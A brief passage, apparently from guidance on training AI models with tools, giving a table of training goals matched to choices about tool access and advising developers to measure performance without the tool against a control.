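| Reasons that a reader can follow | Keep the tool, and check or reward the written steps |
| Protection against badly posed requests | Keep the tool, and test the model with plausible wrong results |
| Practice that should help with other tasks | Remove the tool for that step during training |
| Knowledge of what the model can do alone | Add a test without the tool |

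Real tools sometimes fail or become unavailable. If some tasks will still have to be done when that happens, the developer should list them and compare the model's performance on them, without the tool, to that of a control trained without the tool.
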